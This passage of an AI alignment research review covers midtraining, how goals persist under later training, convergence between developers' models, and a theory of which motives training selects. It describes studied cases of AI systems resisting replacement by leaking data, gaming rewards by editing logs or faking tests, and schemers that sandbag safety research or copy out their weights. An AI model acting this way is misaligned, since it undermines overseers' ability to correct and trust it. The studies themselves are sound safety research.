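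Early goals also persisted. An agent trained to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly favored blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the old goal could also block the new one. An agent trained to reach a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

Brown and Young explain both effects with a simple model. Each feature has a value, and an object is worth the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the object's total reaches a fixed target. Suppose that the target is 6, that every feature is equally easy to learn, and that all values start at zero:

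| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 4.5 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 4.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |

Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 3 each. A red cross is then already worth 3, so the next stage adds only 1.5 to red and 1.5 to cross. Diamond keeps its value because the second stage contains no diamonds and nothing lowers its value.

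The agents in the first three rows all value a red cross at 6, so they would earn the same reward in their last stage of training. But if they had to choose between a blue diamond and a blue cross, the agent trained only on the red cross would favor the cross by about 20 to 1, while the agent that started with the red diamond would favor the diamond by about 4.5 to 1.

The full model allows some features to be easier to learn than others. In the experiments, shape usually mattered more than color, and crosses mattered most. The full model predicted the favored object 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a version that used only the last stage of training and 87.1% for one that used both stages but ignored their order. An agent's earlier training therefore matters a lot, but the order of the stages has only a small effect overall, mainly when the goals share a feature, as in the last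 two rows of the table.

Each agent had only one seed, so we can't tell from this experiment how often a particular early goal would fail to persist. The second stage also put little pressure on the agents to drop the first goal, because an agent that favored blue diamonds lost no reward in mazes that contained only a red cross.

### Giving a language model a motive in advance

Developers can try to set a language model's goal during midtraining by using documents that describe the values they want. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They wrote two model specs, which are documents that set out how a developer wants its model to behave. Both specs included the same preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie, but one based them on affordability and the other on a liking for American culture.

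Two copies of the Llama 3.1-8B base model were each trained on synthetic documents about only one of the specs, then given supervised fine-tuning on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the affordability model favored cheaper options in areas like art, transportation and fashion, and the America model more often endorsed pro-American political opinions. These results are averages over four seeds. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly.

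This is a clear example of midtraining choosing between values that fit the fine-tuning data equally well. However, documents that praise low prices could make a model favor cheap things whether or not it ever sees the cheese conversations. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and tried to separate the two effects. If T is how strongly a model shows a value, they calculated

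(T with both − T with cheese only) − (T with midtraining only − T with neither).

A positive interaction means midtraining added more when the model was also trained on the cheese conversations. Of the 12 results (two values in six models), six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. In Llama, the interaction was 0.16 for the America value and −0.04 for affordability. These were single runs, and Baines and colleagues didn't have all the original data and scoring code, so they may have missed a detail that matters. Still, the effect seems less dependable than the original demonstration suggests.

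Li and colleagues also tried a more realistic test, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can try to prevent this, for example by leaking company data. The midtraining documents explained why an AI system should accept being replaced, and the fine-tuning conversations showed behavior that followed the same spec. Training on both reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning alone, on conversations that included written reasoning, reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%. Because the documents and the conversations supported the same values, the experiment shows that midtraining can extend the effect of fine-tuning, but it doesn't test whether the values would survive training that opposed them.

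### A few conflicting examples

Baines and colleagues designed their main experiment to include such opposition. In a fictional trading world, an AI clerk assigns crews to voyages. It can follow a Charter, which requires crews to be qualified and then gives priority to those with fewer recent assignments, or it can maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crew. The Charter never mentions price.

The researchers midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 190 million tokens of one of three kinds of text: documents about clerks who follow the Charter, documents about clerks who maximize profit, or unrelated text. After general instruction training, they fine-tuned each model on 8,192 assignments for which both motives lead to the same crew. In other versions, they replaced 164 of these examples (2%) with assignments where the motives conflict and the given answer follows one of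 them. The table shows how often the resulting models chose the Charter's crew in new assignments where the motives conflict.

| Midtraining | All examples ambiguous | 2% favor the Charter | 2% favor profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 92% | 13% |
| Unrelated text | 37% | 77% | 5% |
| Profit | 5% | 38% | 0% |

When the examples were ambiguous, midtraining largely determined which motive the model acted on. But 164 conflicting examples were enough to reverse the Charter model's behavior. The profit model was somewhat more resistant to change. When 2% of its examples favored the Charter, it still chose the cheapest crew more often than the Charter's crew (46% to 38%).

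The reversal is easier to understand given which motives fit the data. When all the examples are ambiguous, a perfect Charter follower and a perfect profit maximizer both match every answer. Once 2% of the examples favor profit, the Charter follower can match only 98% of them, so it is outside the near-optimal set at any tolerance below two percentage points. Midtraining determined which motive the model adopted when both fit equally well, but its effect mostly disappeared when profit maximization fit slightly better.

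Increasing the midtraining to a billion tokens barely helped. After training on the 2% of profit-favoring examples, the Charter model followed the Charter 17% of the time, up from 13% with less midtraining.

Asking the models about their values would not have revealed the change. The Charter model with only ambiguous examples and the one with 2% profit-favoring examples showed about the same knowledge of the Charter and about the same stated preference for following rules over making money. They differed when they had to assign crews, and the model with profit-favoring examples also followed the Charter less as the Charter's crew became more expensive.

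Even without conflicting examples, the motive that was stronger before fine-tuning did not always remain stronger. After a small amount of Charter midtraining (5 million tokens), a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model chose the Charter's crew 37% of the time and the cheapest crew 17% of the time. Fine-tuning on ambiguous examples changed these figures to 39% and 53%. Profit may be easier to learn, since it requires only a comparison of total prices, while the Charter requires several checks in a fixed order. In the fruit example, by contrast, both answers are equally easy to strengthen. With 50 million tokens of midtraining, the Charter kept its lead after fine-tuning, 65% to 29%.

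### Reinforcement learning after midtraining

Baines and colleagues also replaced the ambiguous fine-tuning examples with reinforcement learning on ambiguous assignments. This required a model that could reason in writing before it answered. They midtrained the base version of a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, then added the resulting weight changes to the public version, which Google had already post-trained.

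After supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, the Charter-midtrained version followed the Charter much more than the control did. The paper's text puts the gap at 34 points, but its results table puts it at 20. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the gap was only 8 points, and both versions chose the cheapest crew more often than not.

One possible reason is that even before this training, the Charter-midtrained version chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the Charter's crew (32% to 26%). Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, so it could have widened that lead. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the result comes from a single run of each version.

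When the models reasoned before answering, the differently midtrained versions did not converge in this way. The Charter-midtrained version started with a moderate advantage in following the Charter, and 256 steps of reinforcement learning reduced it only slightly. In its reasoning, this version often used the Charter to narrow down the options, sometimes in phrases that appeared only in the midtraining documents, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Training had preserved the model's knowledge of the Charter better than the Charter's influence on its final choice.

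In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test closer to how companies train their models. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained the first on 340 million tokens of stories, articles and other documents about AI systems that behave well, and the second on a similar amount about AI systems that behave badly. The third had neither kind of training. They then gave all three the same reasoning training on mathematics, code and question answering, with no safety training.

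The three versions scored in the expected order on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, but the differences largely disappeared in more distant tests. In conversation, the version midtrained on good behavior and the one midtrained on bad behavior scored about the same on most tests, and the latter did better on one of the exceptions. The average scores of all three versions were statistically indistinguishable on tests in which the model acted as an agent. Further reinforcement learning changed the scores on these distant tests more than the choice of documents did.

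The main evidence that a starting model's goals survive further training comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). They prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three of which were trained on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of the character and values it wants the model to have. All four then went through reinforcement learning, and the three versions trained on the documents kept their advantage on alignment tests throughout. But the reinforcement learning tasks targeted harmlessness, so they rewarded much the same behavior as the documents encouraged. The result is good evidence that the two methods work together, and weaker evidence that values learned from the documents would survive training that neither rewards nor penalizes them.

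In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case, in which the reward favors bad behavior. They midtrained a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on documents about a special mode in which AI systems behave badly for research purposes but stay aligned everywhere else. They then rewarded the model for dangerous advice, using reinforcement learning without written reasoning. A newly invented token in the prompt signaled that the model was in the special mode.

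Without any such precaution, this training made the model misbehave in nearly every test. With the most varied set of midtraining documents, the model almost never misbehaved in any run when the token was absent. With each of the less varied sets, the bad behavior spread outside the special mode in at least one run. Midtraining can therefore affect what a model learns from reinforcement learning without reasoning, though the trading experiment might suggest otherwise. The prompt may explain the difference, because it reminded the model of the midtraining documents in every episode.

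The protection was unreliable, however. The same method did not work consistently at 30 billion parameters and had mixed results at 550 billion. In a version of the experiment that used supervised fine-tuning, telling the 120-billion-parameter model that it was in "quarantine mode", without using the special token, raised its rate of risky advice from 21% to 51%.

### Why the studies disagree

These experiments differ in several ways at once. The table compares what happened after midtraining in each of them.

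| Experiment | Later training | Relation to the midtrained values | Effect of midtraining afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, cheese | Supervised | Fits both values | Clear, but inconsistent when repeated |
| Baines and colleagues, ambiguous examples | Supervised | Fits both motives | Large |
| Baines and colleagues, 2% conflicting | Supervised | Slightly opposed | Mostly lost for the Charter |
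| Baines and colleagues, ambiguous rewards | Reinforcement learning | Fits both motives | Small without reasoning, moderate with it |
| OpenAI | Supervised, then reinforcement learning | Unrelated tasks | Clear only on similar questions |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Supportive | Persisted |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Opposed, but only in a marked context | Large with the best documents |

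Much of the disagreement comes from how close the tests were to the training. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), whose documents OpenAI later reused, reported a large and lasting effect. Tice, Radmard and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and made about 1% of the text synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems. This reduced the rate at which the models chose a harmful option from 45% to 9%. After supervised fine-tuning and a form of preference training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the rate was still 9%, compared with 34% for a model without the documents.

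Tice and colleagues measured this on multiple-choice questions that closely resembled the documents. OpenAI found a smaller effect on the same questions, so the two studies agree that there is an effect where their tests overlap. They also show that reasoning training doesn't remove midtrained tendencies everywhere.

Distance can't be the whole explanation, because the email-agent test was also far from its training data and midtraining had a large effect there. Li and colleagues followed their documents with conversations that demonstrated the same values, while OpenAI followed its documents with mathematics and code. A model may need to practice acting on a value before documents about that value affect its behavior in situations far from its training data.

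The trading experiment partly supports this. The Charter has seven rules for choosing a crew, and one version of the fine-tuning demonstrated only five of them. In the 110-billion-parameter model, Charter midtraining raised adherence to the other two from 19% to 53%, which is still far from reliable. Worked examples in the midtraining documents also mattered. When Baines and colleagues removed them all and left only descriptions of the Charter, the smaller Gemma model followed it 37% of the time after ambiguous fine-tuning, compared with 65% with the examples and 22% with unrelated midtraining.

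The amount of later training also matters. In a second setting, the same researchers invented a programming language with eight unusual rules and described all eight in the midtraining documents. They then fine-tuned on programs that used only four of them. The 110-billion-parameter model followed the other four rules 75% of the time before this fine-tuning, 68% after 256 examples and 50% after 1,024. This suggests that habits can fade when later training doesn't exercise them, although programming rules aren't goals. The maze agents' unused goals seemed less likely to fade, perhaps because the second stage never put those agents in a situation where the old goal applied.

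Training can also make a tendency harder to remove. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) fine-tuned two versions of a model on harmful data, one from before reinforcement learning for beneficial traits and one from after it. On three broad tests of alignment, scores fell by 0.27 to 0.46 for the earlier version but by only 0.07 to 0.16 for the later one. The paper did not test a model given the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning, so a large amount of any reinforcement learning may entrench whatever behavior is present. If so, the long reasoning training that weakens midtrained values could also make the values that replace them more durable.

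The effect of reinforcement learning itself is harder to isolate. OpenAI's reasoning training was extensive and included both supervised and reinforcement learning. The trading experiment compared the two methods on the same task, but it used only one run of each and added the midtraining in an unusual way. It found a smaller effect under reinforcement learning, which is suggestive, but the success of the special-mode experiment shows that this isn't a general rule.

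Differences in ambiguity explain why making 2% of the examples conflict had such different effects across experiments. The conflicting examples in the trading experiment came from the same kind of assignment as the test, while those in the email-agent experiment were short conversations far removed from it. When Baines and colleagues repeated the email-agent experiment with 2% of the answers contradicting the spec, the midtrained Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31%, still well below the 65% without midtraining. With 20% contradictory answers, the rate reached 67%, about the same as before any of this training. Qwen3 returned to its original rate only when 80% of the answers were contradictory.

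Conflicting examples can weaken a midtrained motive even if they support it as often as its rival. In another version of the trading experiment, 10% of the examples favored the Charter, 10% favored profit and the rest fit both. A pure Charter follower and a pure profit maximizer would each match 90% of the answers, but most of midtraining's effect disappeared. Supervised fine-tuning scores the probability a model gives to each answer, so if the prompt doesn't indicate which motive the answer will follow, the best prediction is an even split, and a mixture of the two motives fits the data better than either one alone.

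Fine-tuning data can also reduce the ambiguity directly by including reasons. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI system turned down an unethical way to reach its goal. This lowered the rate of misaligned actions in similar tests only from 22% to 15%. Examples that showed the same decision and also discussed the ethics behind it lowered the rate to about 3%. The actions were equally good in both sets, so the difference must have come from the rest of the text.

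### Missing repetitions

No study has repeated this kind of training many times on a large model. Li and colleagues used four seeds for their main results, on models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. OpenAI trained one model per condition, and Baines and colleagues mostly did the same. O'Brien and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with several seeds at 120 billion parameters and found that the bad behavior appeared at very different times across runs. This is a reason to be cautious about the other studies' single runs.

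A small number of runs is especially likely to miss rare outcomes. If one run in 512 learns an unusual goal, as among the maze agents, four runs have less than a 1% chance of including one that does. A researcher would need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. Common differences between seeds could also change the conclusions about midtraining, because an 8-point gap between single runs of two recipes may be no larger than the gap between two seeds of the same recipe.

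The studies also don't test long reinforcement learning with reasoning in which the reward fits two motives equally well, the combination that matters most for current models. OpenAI's training was long but unrelated to the values it tested, and the ambiguous training in the trading experiment lasted only 256 steps when the model could reason. A first experiment could save compute by starting from a single midtrained checkpoint and repeating only the reinforcement learning, with a few dozen seeds. If nearly all the runs kept the midtrained motive, developers could reliably use the starting model to choose between equally rewarded motives. If the runs split between motives, developers would need to test each trained model separately, even when the recipe and final reward were the same.

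## Whether different developers' models are growing alike

Several studies find that models from different companies make the same mistakes, give similar answers to open-ended prompts and state similar preferences. These models might be expected to differ more than two runs of the same training recipe, which differ only by chance, because companies also use different data, network designs, rewards and instructions to raters. The evidence of similarity is strongest for mistakes on multiple-choice tests, where more capable models resemble each other more. None of these studies shows that stronger optimization is the cause.

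### Shared mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked at questions that both models got wrong. They used answers from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's, with 349 models, and Stanford's Helm, with 71. Helm's questions have three wrong options each, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. The models matched 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

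On Helm, accuracy mattered more than a shared developer. The study's regression implies that two models from different companies give the same wrong answer 74% of the time if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, and 52% of the time if both are one standard deviation less accurate. A shared company adds only about two percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, accuracy made less difference (45% against 39%), while a shared company or base architecture added seven or eight points.

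Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a formula that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is how often the two models would agree if each drew its answer from its own probabilities, and c_exp is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Suppose two models always give one option a probability of 1, and each is right on 70% of four-option questions. Independent models with that accuracy would both be right 49% of the time and give the same wrong answer 3% of the time, so c_exp is 0.52. If the two models actually agree on 76% of the questions, κ is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5.

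Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group that came from other developers. On two benchmarks, κ rose with accuracy.

Both measures treat all wrong options as equally likely to be chosen. A weak model makes many careless errors, while a strong one may fail mainly on questions with a convincing wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Two strong models could then choose the same option marked wrong without otherwise being alike. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the trend. But a hard question doesn't always have a convincing wrong option, so this result doesn't rule out an effect from such options.

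Some models may also have undisclosed ties. On Helm, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models, but such close agreement suggests a common origin.

### Similar answers to open-ended prompts

*Artificial Hivemind* collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 prompts that have many acceptable answers. The average similarity between the embeddings of two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. The average for DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o was 0.81, and their descriptions of a line of phone cases shared whole phrases.

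These numbers are less striking against a suitable baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues found that two answers to the same prompt that express different ideas have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The least similar pairs of models are therefore about as similar as answers with different ideas. Very high similarity was still two to three times as common in the original study as among answers with different ideas. But that comparison uses a figure for repeated answers from the same model, so it is better evidence of repetition within models than of similarity between them.

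Counting ideas avoids this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. In the original study, 90.2% of 2,150 answers from 43 open models made the same comparison. Models from different developers clearly tend to produce the same metaphor for this prompt.

However, people like this metaphor too, and neither study measured how often they would choose it. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with human participants but suspected that AI had written most of the answers. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett that compared language models with people on creative tasks and found that the models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did.

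Models that share a favorite idea can still produce others. Across 12 metaphor topics, the most effective prompt changes, such as asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%.

### Similar preferences

The evidence most relevant to values comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders, then combined the answers into a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

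Their statistical model gives each outcome a utility drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y))/√(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x about 84% of the time. The researchers fitted the means and variances to the observed choices, which gave each model a list of 500 utilities.

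Mazeika and colleagues then calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of lists. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had substantially more similar lists. As scores rose, utilities also varied less among models with similar scores. They call this utility convergence and suggest that overlapping pretraining data causes it, but they did not test this explanation.

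The method could produce some of this trend even if the models' underlying preferences were equally similar at every size. A weak model that always answers "A" appears indifferent once the researchers average over both orders of the options, so its fitted utilities are mostly noise, which lowers their similarity to another model's. If two models' true utilities have a correlation of 0.8, but only 40% of the variation in each model's measured utilities is real, the measured correlation will be about 0.32. If 90% is real, it will be about 0.72.

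Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave more decisive answers and made choices that fitted the utility model better. This raises a serious concern that some of the convergence is only a reduction in noise. Measuring each model's utilities twice, with separate sets of questions, would show how much of it is.

Another weakness of the forced choice is that a model can't answer that it has no preference, so it must choose between two outcomes even if the choice depends on small details of the wording. The stated preferences also predict behavior imperfectly. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest measured utility a little over 60% of the time. In the trading experiment in the previous section, models with similar stated preferences made very different choices.

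There is also no human baseline for the 500 outcomes. If most people would rank many of them the same way, some convergence could come from larger models understanding the descriptions better. A separate analysis of 150 US policy proposals compared AI models with politicians simulated by a language model. Most of the AI models clustered closely together, while the simulated politicians split into left and right. But politicians are unusually divided, and the simulation may exaggerate their differences.

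### Similar internal representations

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose more generally that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" tests whether models are growing alike by comparing language models with image models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, it finds the ten others that the image model represents most similarly, then checks how many of their captions are also among the ten that the language model represents as closest to the original caption. Better language models agreed more with image models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, or an average of fewer than two shared neighbors out of ten. That is well above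 the 0.01 or so expected by chance with 1,024 pairs, but far from complete agreement.

Huh and colleagues offer three reasons to expect convergence:

- Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few.
- Larger models are more likely to be able to represent the best solution.
- Networks tend to learn simple solutions, and this tendency may grow with size.

A larger model class can also contain more near-optimal solutions, as in the eight-input example, so the argument that larger models grow more alike depends on training favoring the same simple solutions.

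Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures of similarity rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. Wider networks get higher scores by chance on measures that compare the whole pattern of representations. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, which raises the best score found by chance. To correct for both, they shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times, reran the whole analysis after each shuffle, and counted only similarity above the level that shuffled data rarely reach.

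This correction lowered the correlation between language-model ability and centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of overall similarity, from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared nearest neighbors stayed near 0.85. More capable models are therefore more alike in which items they represent as close together, but there is much less evidence that their overall representations converge.

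Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, add that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of similarity independently trained models reliably reach. For example, Huh and colleagues found that CLIP, an image model that learned from captions, matched language models better than other image models did, but further training on the narrow task of classifying photographs weakened the match.

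Similar representations also don't guarantee similar processing. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. They divided each network at the layer where its activity first predicted whether its answer would be correct. Average similarity between models (CKA) was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. The 0.875 should be treated with caution, because untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864 across the whole network, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. The drop within the same networks is harder to attribute to width, and suggests that the models encode a problem in similar ways but produce their answers differently.

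Two models can agree completely about the world and still have different values. For example, they can represent a proposed law and all its likely effects identically but differ on whether to support it. Huh and colleagues argue only that models' descriptions of the world converge. Mazeika and colleagues suggest by analogy that models' evaluations converge too.

### Where developers' models still differ

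*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) provides the main evidence against convergence in values. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model must choose between values, and collected responses from twelve leading models. The model families differed systematically in which values they prioritized, even though their developers had similar training objectives.

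Disagreement between models was often a sign of problems in the model specification. Scenarios with high disagreement had 5 to 13 times the usual rate of specification violations. This is partly because models that respond differently can't all comply when the specification requires one particular response. But the researchers also found principles that contradict each other and passages too vague to determine a response. In those cases, models can respond differently while all following a reasonable reading of the text.

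This is compatible with the models having highly similar preferences on average. Suppose two models' utilities follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.9. The models would rank a random pair of outcomes in opposite orders with probability arccos(0.9)/π, or about 14%. With 500 outcomes, that is about 18,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs. Most of these disagreements are close calls, which stress tests seek out. The stress tests therefore show that differences exist, but not how often users would encounter them.

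Developers' base models can also differ in values, as the earlier comparison of reward models built on Llama and Gemma showed. This difference remained despite any convergence in values caused by overlapping pretraining data.

### Possible causes

More capable models usually have more training, more data and later release dates, so a correlation between capability and similarity isn't enough to determine which of at least four plausible causes is responsible.

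Stronger optimization may leave models less room to differ as they approach the lowest possible loss. The agreement bounds described earlier don't directly apply to different developers' models, because they assume that both models are scored on the same data. Developers who train on different mixes of text are minimizing different losses, and even perfect models of those mixes would make different predictions. The agreement between image and language models is the best evidence that something besides copying makes models alike, since neither kind learns by imitating the other's outputs. However, pictures and captions describe the same world, so the agreement can't be attributed to optimization alone.

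Developers draw on much of the same public text. Usama and Chang cite earlier work that identified overlap in data and tasks as a cause of similar representations. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) offers indirect support. Three of four models robustly grouped concepts that often appear together in text, but only one robustly grouped synonyms that look different. This fits shared patterns of word use better than a common understanding of meaning, although four models are a small sample.

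Developers may train a model on another model's answers, either deliberately or because they collected them from the web by accident. This could explain the shared phrases reported in *Artificial Hivemind*, which mentions contamination with synthetic data as a possible cause. Training on such answers would make later models more alike whether or not they were better optimized.

Most developers want assistants that are helpful, polite and harmless, so they may give raters similar instructions that lead them to reward the same style. Goel and colleagues found a stronger trend toward shared mistakes in instruction-tuned models, which suggests that the later stages of training contribute. But instruction data can also contain other models' answers, so this result doesn't separate the effect of similar instructions to raters from the effect of training on those answers.

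Similar rewards and stronger optimization can also work together. Suppose developer A's starting model favors answer X over answer Y by 4 to 1, and developer B's favors Y by 4 to 1. A's reward model gives X an extra 0.05. By the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, the odds of X against Y become:

| KL penalty coefficient β | Model A | Model B, if its reward also favors X by 0.05 | Model B, if its reward favors Y by 0.05 |
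|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 to 1 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
| 0.1 | 6.6 to 1 | 1 to 2.4 | 1 to 6.6 |
| 0.01 | 594 to 1 | 37 to 1 | 1 to 594 |

Weakening the penalty makes the two models agree if their rewards slightly favor the same behavior, and makes them differ more if the rewards slightly favor opposite behaviors. Stronger optimization can therefore make two developers' models either more or less alike.

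### A comparison that would isolate optimization

To isolate the effect of optimization, researchers would need to vary it while holding the overlap between developers constant. They could use two recipes with different network designs and text from separate sources, all written before chatbots were common. Neither recipe would include synthetic data, raters or instruction tuning. They would train each recipe at several model sizes on a fixed amount of text, then compare the resulting models at each size. Using more text instead of larger models would confuse the effect of optimization with that of additional data.

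A second version of the experiment would use the same text for both recipes. If agreement between the recipes rose with model size only in this version, larger models would be learning more from the shared text. If it rose just as much with separate text, optimization itself would be a cause, although separate sources would still contain many of the same facts and clichés.

Researchers could train each recipe with several random seeds to see whether models from different recipes eventually become as similar as two runs of one recipe. They would also have to correct for accuracy and measurement noise, and include value conflicts as well as ordinary test questions. Without the value conflicts, they might find agreement on questions with clear answers and miss a lasting difference in what the models favor.

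The corresponding test for reinforcement learning could start from two developers' existing base models, so it would need much less compute. Researchers would train both models with the same reward model at several strengths of KL penalty, then repeat the training with reward models built from separate groups of raters. If the two models converged under the common reward but not under the separate ones, their similarity would come from what the rewards share, and stronger optimization would only amplify it.

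## Which motives training selects when several earn the same reward

The training score can't distinguish between motives that earn the same reward, so developers need either a theory of which motives training tends to produce or a way to measure the motives themselves. The most developed theory narrows the candidates to three families but doesn't determine which one training will produce. Much of the dispute over that question is about how training selects among equally rewarded motives.

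### How a motive gains influence

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) starts from the idea that training strengthens whatever in a model causes rewarded behavior. Mallen and Shlegeris call any computation that affects the model's actions a cognitive pattern. Motives are one kind, and they can favor outcomes as large as long-term power or as small as closing every bracket in code.

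A pattern's influence is how much the model's actions would change without it. One suggested measure is the KL divergence between the model's action probabilities without the pattern and with it. If a model fakes a test result 50% of the time, and removing the pattern would lower this to 10%, the pattern's influence in that situation is 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.37.

In reinforcement learning, a motive can increase its own influence by favoring actions that earn more than the average reward, because training strengthens the motive along with those actions. We can predict how a motive will fare by working out what a competent model with that motive would do in training, and how much those actions would increase the motive's influence after release.

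Mallen and Shlegeris apply this to a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. To put numbers on it, suppose a task has ten tests, one of which wrongly rejects correct code, and the reward model gives up to 5 points but favors code with impressive-looking comments. Five motives might then earn:

| Motive | Tests passed | Reward model's score | Reward |
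|---|---|---|---|
| Write the code the user wants | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Pass every test | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Pass every test and please the reward model | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Get a high reward | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Gain power after release | 10 | 5 | 15 |

The motive the developers wanted earns the least reward. With a tolerance of 3 points, all five motives are in the near-optimal set. With a tolerance of 1 point, only the three that tie for the maximum reward remain, and lowering the tolerance further can't separate them. More optimization pressure of this kind therefore removes the intended motive but doesn't break the tie. This happens because the reward is flawed. If the tests and the reward model were accurate, the intended motive would also earn the maximum.

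Training favors some motives only while the model lacks certain abilities. A model that wants a high number in the training log can get one by passing tests, which also raises its real reward. If it learns to edit the log directly, it can raise the number without raising its reward, and training stops favoring the motive.

### Three families that can tie for the highest reward

Mallen and Shlegeris sort the motives that can earn the maximum into fitness-seekers, schemers and "kludges", which are mixtures of narrower drives.

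A fitness-seeker wants to be selected, or wants something that leads directly to selection, such as reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) distinguishes fitness-seekers that want a high reward in the current episode (reward-seekers) from those that want to keep affecting the model's behavior after release (influence-seekers). Developers could tell them apart with an "honest test", in which they credibly offer a high reward for something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker would accept, even if it knew the developers would then try to train the tendency away, while an influence-seeker would decline because it would lose its influence by accepting. The test only works if the model believes the offer.

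There are exact ties within this family too. Reinforcement learning credits each action with its return, the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it:

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an episode, so without discounting, every action in the episode has the same return. A model that cares only about the return on its current action then behaves just like one that cares about the whole episode. Redwood Research thinks the first kind might be safer, because a single action is unlikely to be enough to take control from humans.

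A schemer wants to be selected because that would help it achieve a goal later. For example, it might want to fill the world with paperclips, and perform well in training so that it is released with that goal intact. Schemers don't always earn the maximum reward. One might deliberately do poor safety research or try to copy its weights to another computer, and lose reward or get caught as a result. It might also mistake a test for a real opportunity to act.

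A mixture of narrow drives can earn the maximum reward if each drive covers some of the training tasks. For example, one drive could be to pass tests when there are tests, and another to flatter the reward model when there is one. The mixture does worse on new tasks, for which it has no drive yet. If the model can already predict what would earn reward on those tasks, training strengthens a more general motive instead. But developers may use only a handful of reward functions, and then one drive for each is enough.

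All three families would behave the same in training if only one behavior were best. When several behaviors tie, as "apple" and "pear" did, even two reward-seeking models can behave differently in training. Ties between actions and ties between motives are therefore separate sources of variation.

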